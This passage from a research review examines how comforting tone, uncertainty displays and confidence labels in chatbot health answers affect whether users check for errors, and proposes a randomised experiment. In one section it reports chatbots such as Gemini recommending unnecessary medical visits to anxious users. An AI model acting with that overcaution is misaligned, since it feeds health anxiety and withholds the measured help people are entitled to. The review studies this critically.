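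Surprisingly, a warning about answers in general helped people judge particular ones. It may have reminded them to use knowledge they already had, much as the happy students in Bless and colleagues' study could recognise weak arguments when asked to. The woman doesn't have the relevant knowledge. Her three-month interval is also a subtle error, and people missed about two-thirds of such errors even with the warning. Regular users have seen the warning so often that they may no longer read it.

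### Marking what the chatbot is unsure of

The woman can't learn from a general warning that the interval is the doubtful part of the answer. A chatbot could instead say when it is unsure.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues gave Americans eight medical questions with answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. When some of the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system 75% of the time, compared with 81% when it never hedged. They also got more questions right (73%, compared with 64%). Impersonal phrases, such as "It's unclear, but", had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

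Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Hedging probably made people more careful in general, but they still did no better than a group without AI answers, which got 74% right.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design to test more detailed marking of uncertainty. They recruited 192 Americans with university degrees and no medical job. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and a second saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against its main claim, with a score on each. The fourth saw the words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had generated with less confidence.

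The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answers, with approximate values of d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| On the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| On each reasoning step | 48% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| On each word | 43% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

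None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the chatbot from 67.4% to 73.0%. People objected less to both right and wrong answers, so the shading mainly changed how readily they agreed, rather than how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

It seems odd that showing doubt would make people agree more, but they may have taken unshaded words as approved. The shading also reflects how probable each word was according to the model, not whether the statement is true. A model could give "lump" and "swelling" similar probabilities but give "three months" a high one, leaving the dangerous words unshaded.

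Marking the reasoning steps reduced checking. People opened a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% when they were shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere.

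The drop in searches may not have mattered much. People who saw the diagram searched after 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty searched about equally often after both. The diagram may therefore have mainly reduced searches that would only have confirmed a right answer. But the researchers don't suggest that the use of links followed the same pattern to the same degree, and searching more often after wrong answers than right ones did not lead to more correct answers. The diagram showed arguments as well as scores, so the scores may not have caused the change.

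### Confidence labels

A confidence label can do harm if it shows high confidence in a wrong answer. In the *When Should I Trust This?* experiment, 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some users also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

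People could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Those who saw a confidence sign rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.77 out of 5 on average, and incorrect ones 3.62. They also gave answers marked as high confidence an average of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Marking an answer as high rather than low confidence therefore raised its rating about as much as being correct did.

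These effects are small, and the study often found no difference between showing an indicator and showing none. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

The experiment did not record whether people checked anything, but one interview from the same project suggests how a label could discourage checking. The user, one of eight interviewed, took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Other interviewees thought a percentage showed how likely the answer was to be right, or how much of it came from the cited source.

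In the project's survey of 1,000 AI users, 39 said they never verified answers. But people may overstate how often they check. When Yazan and colleagues logged people's browsing, nearly a third visited no site other than an AI tool.

### Hiding doubtful text

Another approach is to remove a doubtful statement before anyone reads it. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 employees of their company, who read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. Different groups saw the original text, a version with either the wrong or the correct facts highlighted, or a version with the wrong facts either cut or made vague. For example, a move to Paris in 1950 might become a move "to another country in the 1950s."

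After each biography, people judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Trust (out of 5) | Correct judgments | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts cut | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

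Cutting the wrong facts or making them vague led to higher trust than in any other group. It also led to more correct judgments than highlighting the wrong facts, although the improvement over the original text was not statistically significant. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia were not significant either.

Higher trust was reasonable here because the text had become more accurate. But people in these groups hadn't become better at spotting errors; they just hadn't been shown the errors.

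The approach depends on knowing which facts are wrong. For this experiment, people had labelled each fact, and the researchers corrected the rewritten text by hand. An automatic system would miss some errors, and readers might trust the remaining errors more if they believed it had removed everything doubtful. If the system cut a wrong statement about cysts but left "three months", the woman could be worse off than with the original answer.

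Vague wording is also better suited to biographies than to medical advice. "See a doctor if the lump is still there after a while" is harder to call false than "See a doctor if the lump is still there after three months", but it could lead to the same delay.

### Whether checking catches errors

Whether it is worth encouraging people to check answers depends partly on how often checking catches an error (q in the earlier calculation).

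*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that search results can help. The study gave 560 people nine answers to general questions. Some saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and others had to search themselves.

Without search results, people rated right answers 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy and subtly wrong ones 3.66, a gap of 0.32. The gap widened to 0.62 when the researchers supplied search results and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People doubted wrong answers more in both cases, but they trusted right answers more only when they searched for themselves.

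Conditions were favourable, since about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer and one group had no choice about searching. Even so, people who searched rated subtle errors 3.42 on average, closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate". Having search results also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, so a company might be reluctant to encourage checking.

A smaller study found less benefit. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, watched 22 people answer four health questions with a search engine and a chatbot side by side, while talking through what they were doing. The researchers took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies.

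| Question | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

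People became much more confident on all four questions, including the two on which they did worse, where the right answer was "no". Looking things up seems to have persuaded people that a treatment works, whether or not it does.

Across the 88 searches, trying to verify information had almost no correlation with getting the right answer (r = 0.03). This is weak evidence that checking is useless. People used both tools more often on the questions they knew least about, so the difficulty of those questions could have hidden any benefit of checking. The researchers also counted fairly superficial steps as verification, such as noticing whether a website looked reputable or whether a claim matched what the person already believed.

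When people used only the chatbot, they checked its answer in just one of 17 cases. That person asked it which studies supported its claim, and got the question right. Others accepted an answer because it was clear and sounded logical. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and gave no sources unless asked.

The two studies are consistent with each other if checking works mainly when people find a page that clearly settles the point. This would also explain Yazan and colleagues' results. To find such a page, the woman has to search for how soon to see a doctor. If she searches for "are armpit lumps usually harmless?", she will find pages that match the chatbot's answer and may feel she has checked it.

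### The lump answer rewritten

The evidence suggests some ways to improve the answer about the lump. The version below illustrates them, but nobody has tested it. Its medical details, including the two-week interval and the source, are part of the example, not medical advice.

> Finding a lump is frightening, and it makes sense that you want an answer tonight. Most armpit lumps are swollen glands or cysts, according to the health service's page on lumps, but I can't examine yours, so I can't tell you which kind it is. I recommend booking an appointment now so that a doctor can examine it within two weeks, the interval the same page gives under "When to see a doctor". I've copied the sentence below, with a link. I suggest checking it before you decide to wait any longer, because a mistake here could delay treatment. I'd ask to be seen sooner if the lump is hard, is growing or doesn't move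 when you press it, or if your breast has changed. Waiting may be difficult. I can help you plan what to ask the doctor, but I won't know more about the lump until someone has examined it.

The comforting sentences in this answer are about the woman's fear and the wait for an appointment, so they would still be true if the lump turned out to be cancer. In that case, "Try not to worry" would have wrongly implied that she had little to worry about.

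Each medical claim needs its own evidence, so the true statement about cysts doesn't show that the interval is right. The answer includes a request that she check the one claim that determines when she sees a doctor, and a sentence copied from the source makes that quick. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people preferred source excerpts because they took less effort to verify. The answer has no confidence score because she might mistake one for proof that somebody has checked the claim.

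She also doesn't need to interpret the warning signs correctly to get an appointment, only to know when to ask for an earlier one.

A chatbot using this format could still make a mistake. It could write "three months" in the same careful style, or invent the sentence it claims to have copied. The link and the sympathetic opening could then make the wrong interval more convincing. A company that trained a chatbot to write this way would also need to retest the chatbot's accuracy, because training models to be warmer has made them less accurate.

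### When caution does harm

A highly anxious reader might find the rewritten answer worse than the original because it tells her to see a doctor, lists signs to look for and reminds her that the chatbot could be wrong. *Position* argues that too much caution harms people with OCD or health anxiety by encouraging them to imagine the worst. They may then check their bodies repeatedly, have unnecessary tests, or avoid clinics for fear of infection.

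For the study, researchers put 21 questions to three chatbots in August 2025. The questions were based on worries that two of the researchers, both current or former OCD patients, had had or could imagine having. One question was whether to worry about rabies after a dog passed close by on the road. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised washing any area that might have touched the dog's saliva and contacting medical authorities. Across all the questions, Gemini recommended an unnecessary medical visit 52% of the time, ChatGPT-5 did so 19% of the time, and Qwen never did.

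The test was small, and one of the people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers. It covered only excessive caution, so it can't show whether the less cautious chatbots would have missed a real emergency.

According to the paper, people with OCD should avoid asking chatbots for reassurance because it can feed the reassurance-seeking cycle, but many will do it anyway. Some don't know they have OCD, which can go undiagnosed for years.

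A harder objection is that chatbots should err on the side of caution, because missing a serious illness usually does more damage than alarming someone unnecessarily. The paper argues that better reasoning could reduce both kinds of mistake. A chatbot that is poor at telling dangerous symptoms from harmless ones has to raise many false alarms to avoid missing an illness, while a better one could raise fewer without missing more illnesses.

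In one of their examples, a user described chest pain that doctors had examined more than 20 times and judged harmless. The doctors had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini told the user to see a healthcare provider if worried. ChatGPT-5 said the risk of an emergency was low and there was no need to go to an emergency department. It suggested ways to manage anxiety and recommended long-term care, but still explained what to do about new or severe symptoms.

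The reassurance in that reply was justified because it was based on the results of those examinations. Nobody has examined the woman's lump, so a similar reply to her would have no such basis. If a doctor had examined it last week and found a cyst, the answer should change, because telling her to book another appointment would be too cautious.

The authors also want chatbots to recognise anxiety from how people phrase their questions. This could help a chatbot choose kinder words, or notice that someone has asked the same thing five times. It would be dangerous to treat fear as evidence that nothing is wrong, because people with cancer are frightened too. The woman's fear is a reason to phrase the advice more gently, but the lump still needs examining within two weeks.

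## How to test for the effect

Doctors could check every fact in the rewritten lump answer and rate how kind it sounds without learning whether readers would look up the interval. Ratings of accuracy and empathy describe only the text, and after reading the same text, one person may check a health service's website while another doesn't.

Expert ratings may not even predict how helpful users find a chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) included 802 US adults preparing for a medical appointment. Google's health app randomly gave each of them one of three chatbots, which ran on the same model but had different hidden instructions. Three doctors rated 272 of the conversations, and participants rated 460, on measures such as how prepared they felt. None of the participants' ratings correlated significantly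 with any of the doctors' ratings.

The researchers were looking for correlations stronger than 0.30, so weaker ones may exist. The doctors also rated more than 90% of the conversations as safe, so participants had little variation in safety to react to. Even so, researchers need to study readers to find out how an answer affects them.

### What health benchmarks grade

The best-known test of chatbots' health answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, describes it as 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. An AI model checks which criteria a chatbot's reply meets. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

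Some of the criteria concern false reassurance, such as whether the chatbot recognises an emergency or admits uncertainty. A reply that told the woman to wait three months could lose marks for that advice and gain some for clear language. But HealthBench can't measure whether she would notice the mistake, because no patient reads the reply.

Its successor for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* lists its three uses as care consultations, documentation and medical research. According to Optometry Times (2026), OpenAI reported that its chatbot for clinicians outscored answers written by physicians. *MDIA* (2026) describes another AI system's results on the test and warns that such scores do not replace studies of real-world outcomes.

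*InclusionMed* (2026) examined 388 medical benchmarks, kept four, and added one of its own. None of the five is mainly about helping patients or the public. It excluded the original HealthBench because that benchmark no longer separated current models well. On HealthBench Professional, the ten best models had a median score of 69.1 out of 100 for patient communication and 55.5 for clinical decision-making. The tasks differ too much to compare these scores directly, but a chatbot that communicates better than it makes clinical decisions could make its mistakes persuasive.

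*CARE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the woman's situation because it tests advice to patients on how soon to seek care. It cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. But CARE-Bench grades only the advice, not what people do with it.

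Scores can also depend on how the criteria are written. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used an AI model to look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, and the model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements. Suppose a ten-point criterion requires a kind answer with the right interval. A kind answer with the wrong interval gets no points, but it would get five if the criterion were split into two worth five points each.

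Simulated patients can't show how reassurance affects the way real users check answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) includes an AI patient instructed to imagine the worst and ask for reassurance. *BayesBench* (2026) has a "cyberchondriac" whose instructions say that the chatbot's reassurances don't work. Such patients are useful for testing how a chatbot handles a persistent user, but their reactions are scripted.

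*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* repeated its trial with AI models simulating the participants. The simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for real people using the same chatbots. They also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users were right or all ten were wrong. How well they named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

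### What a model judge can assess

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to score emotional support from 49 models. In one scenario, another AI model plays a teacher who found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago and has an appointment. She asks for reassurance, although she knows it "helps for maybe twelve minutes".

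GPT-4.1 told her that if she needed reassurance a hundred times, it would be there each time. The judge gave this 9 out of 10 for "advice restraint", which means holding back advice when someone wants to be heard. GPT-5 comforted her briefly, then offered coping scripts and breathing exercises, and scored 4.5.

The judge applied its criterion sensibly, since the teacher had not asked for advice. But according to Salkovskis and Warwick's account of the reassurance cycle, a promise of unlimited reassurance could keep her anxiety going. The breathing exercises might help her more, or she might ignore them and ask again. To find out, researchers would have to count how often real people in her position came back and check whether they kept their appointments.

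Agreement between model judges doesn't show that their ratings match people's either. On 74 real support conversations, ratings by model judges from four families correlated with one another at between 0.75 and 0.85, but with participants' own ratings at only about 0.40. Huang and colleagues reply that people disagree too much about emotional support for their ratings to serve as a standard. That may be true of warmth, but researchers can directly observe whether someone opened a web page.

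A model judge can still help prepare an experiment on readers by checking whether a reply contains comforting phrases or unrequested advice, and whether two versions of an answer state the same facts.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Studies of readers often measure only the final decision. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with AI errors and separated three outcomes: scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism, which is close to vigilance, is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. The review distinguishes attempts at verification from successes, because people can check an answer without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

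All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. A change in reliance alone doesn't show whether people doubted or checked the answer first. For example, if the woman doubted the three months but found only a page about cysts, a study that recorded only her decision to wait would group her with people who never doubted the answer.

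Scepticism can also rise without changing reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements. An experiment on reassurance should therefore measure each outcome separately:

| Outcome | What the woman might do | What researchers could record |
|---|---|---|
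| Scepticism | Doubt the three months | Whether she flags the sentence |
| Attempted verification | Search for armpit lumps | Visits to other sources |
| Successful verification | Find a page that says two weeks | Whether she opens such a page and then flags the error |
| Reliance | Wait three months | When she plans to see a doctor |

### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. Researchers would recruit people with a real but mild health worry, such as a man who has had a cough for a week and fears pneumonia. A nurse would speak to each person first and send anyone with warning signs to a doctor instead. The woman with the lump, for example, could not take part because she needs an examination.

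Each participant would read one answer about their own symptom. Suppose the symptom is a cough of a kind that usually clears up within three to four weeks. The correct answer would give that time, and the wrong answer would give ten days but otherwise be identical. Each answer would have a neutral and a comforting version. The comforting version might add "It's unsettling when a cough won't go away", and the neutral one a sentence of the same length about how the answer is organised. Neither version would include "this is nothing serious", because that is a medical claim.

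Doctors should write the answers in advance. A live chatbot might change its facts along with its tone, as the warmth-trained models did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

In a third condition, participants would do a five-minute breathing exercise, to calm them without comforting words, and then read the neutral answer. Participants in the other two conditions would first listen to a dull five-minute talk, so that all groups waited equally long. Each condition would have one group that reads a correct answer and one that reads a wrong answer, and the researchers would assign people to the six groups at random.

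For each participant, the experiment would run as follows:

1. He rates from 0 to 10 how anxious he feels at this moment, and estimates the chance that the cough is serious.
2. He listens to the talk or does the breathing exercise.
3. He reads the answer, with a button beside each sentence for flagging a mistake, and repeats both ratings.
4. He has ten minutes to do whatever he would normally do before deciding about the cough. A browser extension logs visits to other sources, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.
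5. He says what he plans to do. Only then do the researchers ask whether any sentence was wrong.
6. The nurse corrects any error.
7. A week later, he reports whether he asked about the cough again, whom he asked, and whether he sought care.

The researchers would use the flags to calculate d′ and c for each condition. H is the share of people shown the wrong answer who flag the ten-day sentence, and F is the share shown the correct answer who flag the correct form of that sentence. The researchers should analyse flags made before and after the question in step 5 separately. If comfort reduces only the flags made before the question, people could still recognise the error but were less inclined to look for it, like the happy students in Bless and colleagues' experiment.

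Asking about anxiety before people can check might weaken the effect of relief, just as asking about the weather removed its effect in Schwarz and Clore's study. The researchers could leave the question out for a random half of participants and see whether those who are asked it check more.

The follow-up should distinguish reassurance seeking from following medical advice. *Can I Trust My Body?* recommends this for people who monitor their bodies as part of a care plan. If the nurse told the man to take his temperature each evening, doing so doesn't mean his worry has returned.

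### Why relief might not be the cause

The people who feel most relieved could check least even if relief has no effect on checking. This could happen if trusting people are more likely to feel relieved and also less likely to check for other reasons. Imagine 100 trusting people, 80 of whom feel relieved, and 100 sceptical people, 20 of whom feel relieved. In the trusting group, 20% of those who feel relieved check the answer, as do 20% of those who don't. In the sceptical group, both rates are 60%.

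| | Relieved | Not relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting people who check | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Sceptical people who check | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Everyone who checks | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

Relieved people check far less overall, but only because more of them are trusting. Other differences between people could produce the same pattern. Someone who gets the same cough every winter may be easy to calm and also see no reason to look anything up.

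Randomly assigning the tone doesn't remove this problem. The experiment could show that comforting words reduce checking, but the words might do this by making the answer seem trustworthy, while separately lowering anxiety. Statistical methods can estimate how much of the effect passes through relief, but only by assuming that nothing else influences both relief and checking.

The breathing exercise helps because it lowers anxiety without making the answer any friendlier. If 40% of people with the neutral answer check it, the main explanations predict different results:

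| Explanation | Comforting answer | Breathing exercise, then neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relief reduces checking | 30% | 30% |
| Tone reduces checking | 30% | 40% |
| Neither does | 40% | 40% |

These figures depend on the exercise calming people as much as the comforting sentences do, which a pilot study would have to establish. If people who did the exercise checked more than the neutral group, that would support the view that anxiety impairs judgment. The estimates of how serious the cough is would help show whether people checked less simply because they thought less was at stake.

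The exercise calms people gradually and before the answer, so it can't reproduce the sudden relief from fear in Dolinski's experiments. A result of 40% after the exercise would be evidence against an effect of calm in general, but sudden relief might still make people careless for a minute.

### How many people it would need

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

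Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who check in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 40% to 30%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

That is about 350 people per group, or 2,100 across all six groups. The 40% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, where people checked 34% of answers with a web search when they saw no sign of uncertainty.

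Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. A fall from 40% to 35% would take nearly 1,500 per group to detect. It would take about 730 per group to show that comfort lowered checking of wrong answers by ten percentage points but left checking of right answers unchanged.

With groups of 350, the experiment would also measure the criterion (c) more precisely than sensitivity (d′). If people in the neutral condition flagged 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.2 in c, but d′ would have to change by about 0.4. If comfort had effects as large as warmth did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, this one would probably detect the rise in c but miss the much smaller fall in d′.

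A null result for the breathing exercise would also be hard to interpret. If exactly 40% of users checked the answer both with and without the exercise, the 95% confidence interval would still include a fall of about 7 percentage points.

The follow-up could easily get too few replies. Tan and colleagues sent a survey after 14 days and received replies for only 95 of 866 conversations. At that rate, a group of 350 would shrink to 38, which is enough to detect only differences of roughly 30 percentage points or more. Phoning participants and paying them for their final answers would probably increase the response rate.

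### Giving worried people wrong answers

The experiment would take people with a real worry and deliberately show about half of them a false statement about their own health. An ethics committee should approve this only if the error is harmless and the correction is reliable.

The ten-day figure meets the first condition. It is comforting because it implies a quick recovery, but someone who kept believing it would at worst see a doctor sooner than necessary. An error that led people to wait longer would be more like the lump example, but it could harm them if the correction failed. The experiment would therefore leave out the kind of error that matters most. People with mild worries also have less fear to relieve, so a small effect on people with coughs would not show that the effect is small for people with lumps.

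The nurse should give the correction within minutes, along with a page that confirms the right figure. In Sen and Lee's experiment, corrections greatly reduced belief in a false health claim, but showing a correction doesn't guarantee that everybody takes it in. Each participant should therefore state the correct figure before leaving.

People who quit early are a bigger risk, because they could miss the correction. In Tan and colleagues' study, 42% of conversations ended before the user had finished. The experiment would be safer in a clinic or on a supervised video call, with the correction also sent automatically to anyone who leaves early.

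Participants can't give fully informed consent if nobody tells them about the errors, but a detailed warning would make them look for mistakes. One compromise is to tell them on the consent form that some of the information may be wrong and that a nurse will correct it before the end. Like the general warning in the *Fakes of Varying Shades* experiment, this might make people a little better at spotting errors. Every group would get the same form, so it wouldn't favour one over another, but it might make the effect of comfort harder to detect.

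At the end of the session, the nurse should also explain that the researchers planted the error and offer to withdraw people's data. *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about using chatbots for sensitive health topics, debriefed its participants and gave them further resources on AI and health. Worried people would also need someone to call if the experiment made them more anxious.

Because the man is told immediately that ten days was wrong, his behaviour at the follow-up a week later can't show what he would have done if he had gone on believing it. The follow-up is most informative for people who read correct answers, because it could show whether comfort or the breathing exercise led them to ask fewer questions or seek less care. The researchers could wait until after the follow-up to tell these participants that the study was comparing tones.

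Researchers could randomly give users of an ordinary chatbot either a comforting or a neutral version, much as Tan and colleagues assigned different instructions. This would show how tone affects checking in everyday use, without researchers having to plant errors. But the two versions might make different mistakes, and the researchers would have to read the answers quickly enough to warn anyone who had received dangerous advice.
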